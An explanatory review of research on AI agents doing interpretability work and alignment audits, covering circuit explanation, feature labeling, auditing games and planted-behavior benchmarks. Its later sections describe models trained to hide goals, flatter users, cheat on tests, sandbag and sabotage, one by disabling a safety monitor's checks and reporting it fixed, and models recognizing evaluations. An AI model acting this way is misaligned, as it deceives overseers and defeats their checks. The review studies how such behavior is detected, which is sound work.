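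### Six circuits that experts had already explained

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent six circuits that human researchers had explained in published studies. In the best known, GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the original analysis, some attention heads detect that John's name appears twice, others keep the model from choosing it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Another circuit does the same task in Pythia-160M. The other four complete acronyms, compare numbers, recall the colors of objects, and track which object is in which box.

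The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's 8 to 64 components, so it had to work out what each component does but didn't have to find the circuit. It could patch activations, check which earlier words an attention head draws on, and use the logit lens, a method that shows which word the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Claude then grouped components with similar explanations, as the human researchers had done.

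For comparison, the same model wrote one-shot explanations from a fixed set of results, which the researchers had produced with the same tools on ten prompts. Both systems had experimental results, but only the agent could request more.

GPT-5 acted as the judge, picking the closest match for each new explanation from the experts' explanations of that circuit. The agent made 6,382 tool calls over three repetitions, about 14 per component, and did no better overall than the one-shot system. Both were competitive with the experts, but neither matched them consistently.

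This test shows no gain in yield from letting the agent choose its experiments, if a finding is a correct explanation of one component. One likely reason is that the agent started with much of the same data, including attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts, so its 14 calls had to improve on a first guess that was probably already fairly good.

### Disputed answers and remembered ones

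Haklay and colleagues argue that a comparison with published explanations can mislead in three ways.

The experts' explanations may be wrong or only partly right. One published analysis calls a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 texts from a large general collection, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly reports this loses points for disagreeing with the experts. In the task about objects in boxes, both systems found several heads that didn't consistently behave as the published explanation describes.

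The comparison also doesn't account for how a system reached its answer. The agent tested its ideas about the Mary and John circuit on new sentences, including one about a company sending a proposal to a client, to see whether a head works only with people's names. The one-shot system couldn't do this. An explanation that has passed such a test deserves more trust than a lucky guess. But as long as both systems give equally good answers, the agent's better process has increased confidence in the findings without adding new ones.

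Memory is a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit, it listed specific heads and their published roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the study. The researchers could easily have missed this, because during the test Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. For the boxes task, Claude could guess an algorithm similar to the published one. Few circuits have published explanations, so a model that has read about them can do well without discovering anything.

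### Shuffled results and swapped weights

To see how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the Mary and John task. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

With α = 0, the system receives the real results, and with α = 1 it receives only noise. The accuracy of both systems fell substantially once α went above 0.7. Noise would have made little difference if Claude were only reciting the published explanation, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

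At lower noise levels, accuracy hardly fell. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may have detected the real pattern despite the noise. For example, if the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and shuffling moves that 90% to a random word, then with α = 0.6, "Mary" keeps about 36% and the random word gets about 54%. If the random word changes from prompt to prompt while the correct name keeps appearing, the pattern is still visible.

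Haklay and colleagues also devised a measure that doesn't require expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights that determine which words each head attends to and, separately, the weights that determine what information it copies. They defined the distance between two heads as the average change in the model's predictions over 40 examples.

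A good grouping puts heads together if the distance between them is small. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, and negative if it is closer to another group. The table gives the average scores for five of the six circuits.

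| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Averaged over the five circuits, random groups scored −0.24, the experts' groups 0.13, the agent's −0.01 and the one-shot system's −0.03. Both systems' scores were therefore roughly 60% of the way from the random score to the experts' score. The agent scored higher on two circuits and the one-shot system on three, but most of these differences are no larger than the normal variation between runs.

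This is better evidence that the agent's extra freedom didn't help, because the experts' mistakes can't lower the agent's score on this measure. But the measure only checks which heads belong together, not whether anyone has correctly described what they do, and even the experts' groups score only 0.02 on the colored-objects circuit. Both systems did worst on the boxes task, which has the largest circuit, with 64 heads.

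### Circuits built from known programs

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small circuits with 163 components, using circuits whose explanations hadn't been published, so the agents couldn't recall them. A compiler first turns a short program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x's, into a network. The researchers then train a new network whose weights look more natural but whose components still carry out the same steps, so the correct role of every component is known from the program.

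The agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis about its role, and tests it by intervening in the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent can try again, up to three times in total. Finally, it gives each component one of five labels and a written description, and states what the whole network does.

| Language model | Correct labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
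|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The labels are clearly more accurate than always choosing the most common one, which would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are weaker. A fully correct description earns 1 and a partly correct one 0.5, so even the best average, 0.59, means that many were wrong or incomplete. The scoring is deliberately strict, because it uses the lower of two AI judges' ratings. Human judges agreed substantially with these scores on a sample.

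Identifying the whole task is easier than it looks, because the agents see five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. On a subset of 31 networks, Khan and colleagues tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same language model but without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task just as often, about 77% of the time. In 12 cases it only observed the network, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent can therefore identify the task without learning anything about the network's parts.

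Most failures came during testing. In a sample of 17 components, nearly all hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed, but the experiments to check them were often incomplete. In one network that flags spam words, for example, an agent guessed that a component combines information from earlier words, when it actually checks each word separately. The agent planned to disable part of the component and see whether the network did worse, which could show that the component matters but not whether it uses earlier words.

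GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but designed weaker experiments. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, which better tools could probably prevent.

Khan and colleagues also removed the testing stage, so that the agent kept its first hypothesis. Accuracy on the whole task fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen3-Coder. Description quality fell by at most 0.07. The extra experiments therefore helped only modestly, and they helped most with the two models whose code usually worked.

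The ranking changed in a test on a real language model. Khan and colleagues asked agents to explain ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanies the answer for one that produces it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results cast doubt on how well findings from small artificial circuits carry over to real language models.

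### The right feature among 131,072

When Tan and colleagues had ten agents search for features, they compared each choice with a reference feature selected by experts. The 20 tasks covered concepts such as cats, tax filings and Portuguese. The overall score is the average of three parts:

- **Rank** measures how strongly the feature stands out from all the others on relevant texts, compared with the experts' feature. The experts' own score is always 100.
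- **Selectivity** measures how well the feature's activation separates texts about the concept from other texts. Perfect separation scores 100, and chance scores 0.
- **Steering** measures how much more the model's output expresses the concept when researchers amplify the feature. They compare this with ordinary output and with the effect of amplifying a random direction.

| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
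|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 (best overall) | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Grok 4.6 (best at steering) | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest overall) | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The best agents were almost as good as the experts at finding a feature that responds to the right texts, but only about half as good at finding one that changes the model's output in the right way. Part of this gap may be due to their tools. Before submitting a feature, the agents could measure its activation on any text they wrote, but they couldn't amplify it and see what happened.

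The comparison favors the experts in other ways. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature did, scoring 88.8 against 85.0. But hundreds of other features were more active on Portuguese texts, so the feature's rank score was only 4, and its overall score was 64 against the experts' 95. The researchers also selected most of the experts' features using the test texts, which the agents never saw.

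Neither problem explains the whole gap. Without the rank score, Kimi K3 averages 61.6 and the experts average 78.3, which narrows the gap only from about 20 points to about 17.

Tan and colleagues found that agents often designed a good experiment and then misread the result. For the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 compared matching sentences in three languages. The feature it chose activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), so the agent's own data showed that it was the wrong feature. The agent submitted it anyway, and amplifying it produced no Portuguese.

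GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature for clinical symptoms. Its candidate activated at 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, but the agent dismissed this as negligible. The feature probably represented the format of medical documents. When researchers amplified it and asked the model to introduce itself, the model wrote a rambling patient history.

The same agents can also read their results correctly. In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44.00 and 24.54. It concluded that the feature responds to the letters "cat" rather than the animal, rejected it, and chose the experts' feature instead.

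These errors lower the yield, and running more experiments can't easily fix that. Claude Opus 5 had the measurement it needed to reject its Portuguese feature but misread it, and more measurements would not have helped if it had misread those too.

### Human experts who scored below the machines

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent they built to correct faulty feature labels. They began with Delphi, a widely used program that writes one-shot labels for SAE features, checked its labels for 50 features by hand, and judged 19 labels faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the texts that activate a feature even though the feature's main role is to influence the next word. Three were unclear and two were false.

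Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could test a feature's label on new texts, look at weaker activations, and amplify the feature. They compared it with Delphi on 27 features, using detection, fuzzing and a third automated score. The agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%.

Human interpretability researchers then explained the same features, using similar tools. They averaged only 67.6% and had the best score on just one feature. On detection (predicting which texts activate the feature), they scored 58%, not far above chance.

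Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations were better and that the scoring penalized them for being careful. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and to the "to" in "to date", and it scored 59%. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top examples given to Delphi, and the patterns among these weaker activations are much messier. An explanation that covers them needs qualifications, which seem to make the language model apply it less accurately.

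Another possibility is that the experts' explanations really were worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe the explanations are good mostly because of their own criteria and manual checks. But another expert explanation, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, scored only 30.5% on detection. An explanation with no information should score close to 50%, so the scoring model was probably applying this one backward. The scoring model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small, and a stronger model might handle qualifications better.

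The scoring also changed how the agent behaved. On one feature, it tested four theories, then tried 45 rewordings of its explanation and gained 2%, without investigating further. About 15% of features are best explained by their effect on the output, but the agent seldom amplified features because doing so didn't improve its score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. As in drug discovery, a large search guided by a score with low validity can select results that score well without being better.

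In several runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. Explaining each feature cost $0.39 to $1.70. At that price, labeling the 30 million features Anthropic found in one model would cost $12 million to $51 million.

### Do hard features benefit more?

Repeated refinement improved results in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. On SAE features that are hard to interpret, its agents' explanations had 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than those of existing methods. The researchers could not make sense of one feature until an agent worked out that it responds to conceptual parallelism.

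The paper suggests that some features seem beyond human understanding only because people and programs have tried to explain them in a single pass. If so, agents could be useful even if they rarely beat one-shot labels on average. Most of the agents' experiments on easy features would be wasted, but they could explain some features that one-shot methods would never get right.

The other evidence that agents help with hard features is mixed. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent improved on some of Delphi's failures. For example, Delphi linked one feature to the word "on", while the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. The French feature that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe is a similar success. But when Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped features by how much of their activation comes from a single word, the agent did better than Delphi only in the group where one word dominates,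 by about 2 points. It trailed by about 2 points on the most diffuse features, which should be the hardest to explain. Each of these two groups had only five features, so the result is weak evidence against a benefit on hard features, and it doesn't support one.

### Did the experiments fail, or did the scores?

Two studies of automated scoring support Parkhamchuk and Payne's suspicion about the scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The program that builds these tests marks words for a language model to judge, with an average of 3.6 marks in wrong examples and 1.9 in right ones. A simple rule that counts the marks, given the number in a wrong example, was correct 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations.

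A rule can score 97% on fuzzing without reading the explanation, which makes a score of 84% sound much less impressive. This doesn't prove that the language models used the same shortcut. When Chen removed the clue the rule relies on, the language model he tested scored about the same. He also didn't find that published rankings of explanations are wrong.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found another weakness by comparing trained language models with versions that had randomized weights. Fuzzing scores for SAE features were similar in both. A random network can still respond consistently to particular words, so some explanations of its features may be accurate. But it has learned nothing, so a similar score for a trained network is poor evidence that an explanation captures what the network learned.

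Faulty scores can't be the whole explanation, though. They don't explain why Claude Opus 5 chose a Portuguese feature that was more active on English, and Haklay and colleagues found no clear benefit even when they measured groupings by swapping weights.

A fairer test of whether extra work helps would use a score that doesn't depend on the wording of an explanation. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) comes close with a benchmark of 42 damaged networks. Each network contains two or three planted faults. An agent has to repair it by editing its weights, without training it or being told that anything is wrong. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair restores on hidden test data.

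The agents did much better with more time. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon restored 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours. It typically ran 14 tests of the network in the shorter time and 93 in the longer. GPT-6.2 Sol improved from 50% to 65%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 27% to 58%.

Most models in the benchmark located a fault in at least two-thirds of their attempts, but they often undid a correct repair. In 85% of these cases, the repair had not yet improved the score. Faro and colleagues designed the faults so that fixing just one of them restores less than a fifth of the lost performance. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was more likely to keep such repairs. In one case, it kept a repair because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones. Claude Fable 5.2 found the same fault but dropped the fix after seeing no gain. Astra restored 80% of the lost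 performance across all 42 networks, taking 25 minutes on each.

An agent may be able to repair a network without being able to explain it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an agent may find an edit that improves a benchmark score through search, without understanding the network. Faro and colleagues reduced this risk by rejecting faults that simple tricks could fix, but they didn't ask agents to explain the networks or compare the agents with human experts.

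The results so far suggest that extra experiments help when an agent can interpret them and the score can measure the improvement. Khan and colleagues found a modest benefit with known circuits, and Faro and colleagues found a large one with repairs. The comparisons that found no benefit used weaker scores, but they also used older models (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025). No model released before September 2026 repaired more than one of Faro and colleagues' 42 networks. Repeating the weight-swapping test with current models, on circuits with no published description, would help show whether the weaker scores or the older models explain the lack of benefit.

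## Do more agents find more hidden problems?

Tests on single components measure how well an agent explains part of a network, but people often want to know something about the whole model, such as whether it has a hidden goal. An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviors. Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a problem in a model and having other people or agents look for it. The answer in these auditing games is known, so researchers can calculate a success rate. The first large auditing game, in 2025, also provides a rare measure of how much human work an interpretability task takes.

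### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game built around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers much as a human rater would. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents describing these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It exploited the other five as well, which suggests it had learned a general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it never to admit this goal.

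Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After investigating openly, each team received one example of the model's odd behavior. To win, a team had to explain the cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* and a reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describe what each team could use.

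| Team | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Both succeeded |
| 3 | Yes | No | Succeeded |
| 4 | No, could only send prompts | No | Failed |

In the best team, one researcher found the documents about reward models after 90 minutes. A team with these documents could easily get the list of mistakes by reading it there or asking the model for it. Samuel Marks, one of the study's lead authors, told VentureBeat that human teams generally spend "a few days" on an audit. A team of four working three eight-hour days would use 96 person-hours, which is 64 times the researcher's 90 minutes. The human effort is therefore uncertain by a large factor, even for a single model with a known answer.

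The researcher who took 90 minutes used a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one connected to the planted documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text with a similar meaning worked equally well, so this quick success is weak evidence for interpretability. The autoencoder was more useful than text search when researchers started from an omelette recipe containing chocolate. The search returned other recipes, but the autoencoder revealed features for reward models' mistakes. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

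Anthropic considers the training data crucial, since the only team without it lost. But that team also lacked the weights, so the game can't show how much each kind of access helped.

### One agent and ten agents

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an investigator agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent continue from their pooled findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

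According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading group notes on Anthropic's study, the outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. Each report came from a run of three to eight hours. A pooled attempt therefore used 30 to 80 hours of agent time, plus the outer agent's own work, and most such attempts failed.

All three human teams with access to the data won, but three teams are too few to give a reliable success rate for people. The agents' success rates may be too high because Anthropic used this game both to develop its agents and to test them. Anthropic acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative.

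Narrowing the search may help as much as adding agents. Boyer reports a top success rate of 44% for finding the root cause, and says the agent did far worse when its interpretability tools covered text from all three stages of training. If the 44% comes from the narrower search, as seems likely, knowing which part of the data to search helped about as much as pooling ten reports.

### The arithmetic of parallel runs

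If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Anthropic's agent, p is 0.13, so each run fails with probability 0.87.

| Runs | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 94% |

Ten runs should include a correct report 75% of the time, but the pooled system succeeded only 42% of the time. It did about as well as four runs would if someone could always recognize the correct report.

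Recognizing a correct report is the hard part. Of every 100 sets of ten reports, about 25 contain no correct one, 37 contain exactly one, and 38 contain two or more. When only one report is right, the outer agent has to choose it over nine wrong ones. This is harder if several agents settle on the same plausible mistake, because their agreement looks like confirmation and the correct report looks like an outlier.

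Shared fixations don't lower the 75%, because the agents are copies that start from the same point with the same target, so the 13% already includes any mistake they all tend to make. The gap between 75% and 42% therefore comes from what happens after the runs. An outer agent that succeeded whenever two or more reports were right, and rarely otherwise, would come close to 42%. This is only a guess, since the outer agent could also combine partial clues from reports that were all wrong.

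In the effort formula, throughput rose tenfold but yield fell. A thousand single runs would produce about 130 correct reports, while the same runs pooled in groups of ten would produce 42 correct answers. With a reliable way to check each report, an auditor could stop at the first correct one, after about eight runs on average. The pooled system needed about 24 runs per success, so a reliable check would have helped roughly as much as tripling the number of agents.

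### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Testing agents on a single planted goal reveals little about how they would do on other problems. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases.

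The researchers made four versions for each behavior, 56 models in total. Half of the models learned the behavior from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained the models to keep the behavior secret in one of two ways. Some models only imitated answers that revealed nothing, while others were also penalized for answers that gave the behavior away.

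The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. Human auditors could not repeat an audit like this, because they would know the answer after solving a model once. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. This criterion is generous, because a real auditor would still have to find the right guess among the ten.

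| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without chat formatting. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. All three put the model in a situation unlike those in which it learned to keep its secret.

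The techniques improved the agent's results only when it had a helper, a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all, and returns the results. For example, one tested model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When the helper had the model write messages as a user, the model often introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, because its training had included many such users. The agent followed up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

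Part of the gain from text completion may not carry over to other models. Text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models that learned from documents. This is unsurprising, because a model that has learned from documents about itself will readily continue one. The overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations.

### Where internal tools helped

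White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped mainly on the easiest group, the models that learned their secret from documents and learned to keep it by imitation. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training penalized confessions, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents without them.

In one of the better cases, a model argued against AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 by prefilling with a helper, which required no access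 to the model's internals.

These results are disappointing, because interpretability should matter most when a model hides things well in conversation. Some evidence suggests that it could still help in such cases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the 2025 game and trained it harder to conceal its goal. Prompts that had worked on the original, including user sampling, revealed almost nothing. One internal feature still activated when the model recommended a movie for no reason, added needless decimal places, or exploited other supposed mistakes of reward models. The researchers are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an auditing team uncover the goal.

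### Good evidence and poor audits

A tool can return evidence that points to the hidden behavior without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried the tool. When prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have written anyway.

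A tool can also draw agents away from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found its tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted, but found its strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering toward honesty hurt results more, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agents investigated those.

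Even an agent that looks at the right evidence may not form the right hypothesis. The agent investigating the model that cheats at programming saw an autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. It then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model was writing answers for specific test cases. Someone who already knows the answer can easily see that the feature is relevant, so a tool looks better in a test that only checks whether its output contains a clue than in one where an agent must find the problem.

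Haiku 4.5 was not a strong model even when the study came out, so more capable agents may close some of this gap. The helpers' success also shows that some of the gap is simple to fix, since the helpers only do what the agent could have done by itself.

AuditBench also shows that an average success rate is a poor guide to the value of more runs, because models differ in difficulty. The default agent's average is 35.5%. If every model were equally hard and runs were independent, at least one of ten runs would succeed 99% of the time. But when an agent finds a behavior in only 1 of 16 runs, ten runs would all miss it about half the time. A second run also adds little when the agent already finds the behavior in 60 of 64. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the default agent never found the behavior in some models that oppose AI regulation, so more copies of it would probably add little there.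 An agent with different tools could help more, as Petri's summaries did for models that agree too readily.

### Audits of the newest models

Anthropic now uses agents like these to audit new models before release. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how the company tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An investigator model ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. It could write the tested model's instructions, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model scored the behavior on about 30 scales.

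Anthropic uses the scores to compare its models. In July 2026, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, and in September it reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. Its alignment assessments also draw on other evidence, such as reports from early users, monitoring of internal use, and a review of training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses these assessments as one of four arguments that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

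Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of this audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur switched off the monitor's checks for misbehavior and reported that the monitor was fixed. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

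The agent had found evidence against all three saboteurs, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. The system lost that evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehavior. For example, if 1,990 transcripts score 2 and 10 score 10, the average is only 2.04. Running 20,000 sessions with the same share of sabotage gives the same average, even though there are now 100 incriminating transcripts.

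In this game, more sessions gave a human reader more to find but did not by themselves produce a better verdict. By Amdahl's law, the time needed for reading would also limit how quickly the audit could finish, however many agents ran at once. The test was easy in that the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, but unusually hard in that the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated scores would have exposed all three saboteurs in a comparison with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

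A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognize audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator use interpretability tools to check audit transcripts for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, the investigation connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. This is a good use of interpretability, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If the model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, thousands of similar sessions will all overstate how well it behaves.

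### Are planted behaviors easier to find?

One objection to all these games is that researchers planted the problem through a short, narrow round of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually throughout training.

AuditBench supports part of this objection, because the way researchers planted a behavior strongly affected how easily agents found it. Averaged across all tool sets, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned the behavior from documents and learned to hide it by imitation, but 22.2% of the time on models that learned it from conversations and were penalized in training for confessing. In this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training in secrecy, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of prompts, compared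 with about 9% for models trained on conversations.

The model in the 2025 game had also learned about its supposed goal from documents. When it generated text without a prompt, 2.4% of the outputs revealed something about reward models' mistakes. Anthropic's researchers called this an artifact of how they had trained the model. A goal that develops by accident is unlikely to come with documents describing it, so the 13% and 42% are probably too high for natural problems of similar subtlety, though nobody knows by how much.

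But planted problems are not always easy to find. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which human auditors had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Two of the five were sandbagging. The auditors classified one model correctly at first and two after they were allowed to train the models further, but they would have classified three correctly by calling all five honest.

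Some natural problems may also be easier to find than planted ones, since nobody has trained the model to hide them. Anthropic reports that one of its agents found several unplanned behaviors in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. In July 2026, Anthropic described further harmful behavior in frontier models. It found this behavior by running Petri on simulated deployments, after people had thought up scenarios in which an agent might do harm.

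Applicants for a grant on Manifund, a funding website, argue that tools like Petri have sped up the discovery and measurement of misbehavior but don't find new categories of it. They have an interest in this conclusion, but it is consistent with how Anthropic uses Petri. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes that auditing become a field that measures its progress with scores. Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which researchers can't compare numerically with the old ones. A score based on 14 known behaviors can show that one tool finds them more often than another, but finding a fifteenth kind wouldn't raise the score.

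There is no complete list of natural problems, so researchers can't calculate what share of them the agents find. They could still record the problems that agents missed and people found later, which would give a minimum for the number missed. Boyer gives examples, noting that Anthropic's investigator agent found harmful content when it audited production models but missed subtler behaviors such as blackmail.

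## Are large networks now mostly understood, and did agents make the difference?

Researchers can now describe most of the neurons they have examined in several large language models, but they still can't explain most of what those models do. Agents write many of the descriptions, but the share of readable neurons has probably risen since 2023 mainly because the networks, tools and criteria have changed.

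The debate began in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are much easier to read than most of the field believes. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped write both the 2020 circuits proposal and OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons, so the essay partly corrects its author's earlier conclusions.

### Cats, cars and dogs

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated. One famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks have more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons. If that is right, which concepts share a neuron is almost arbitrary, and researchers have to separate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, before studying them.

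Cammarata now thinks researchers misread the early evidence for this. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. This explanation can be tested, because other objects with the same shape should also activate the neuron.

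Another important example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car signal from this combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

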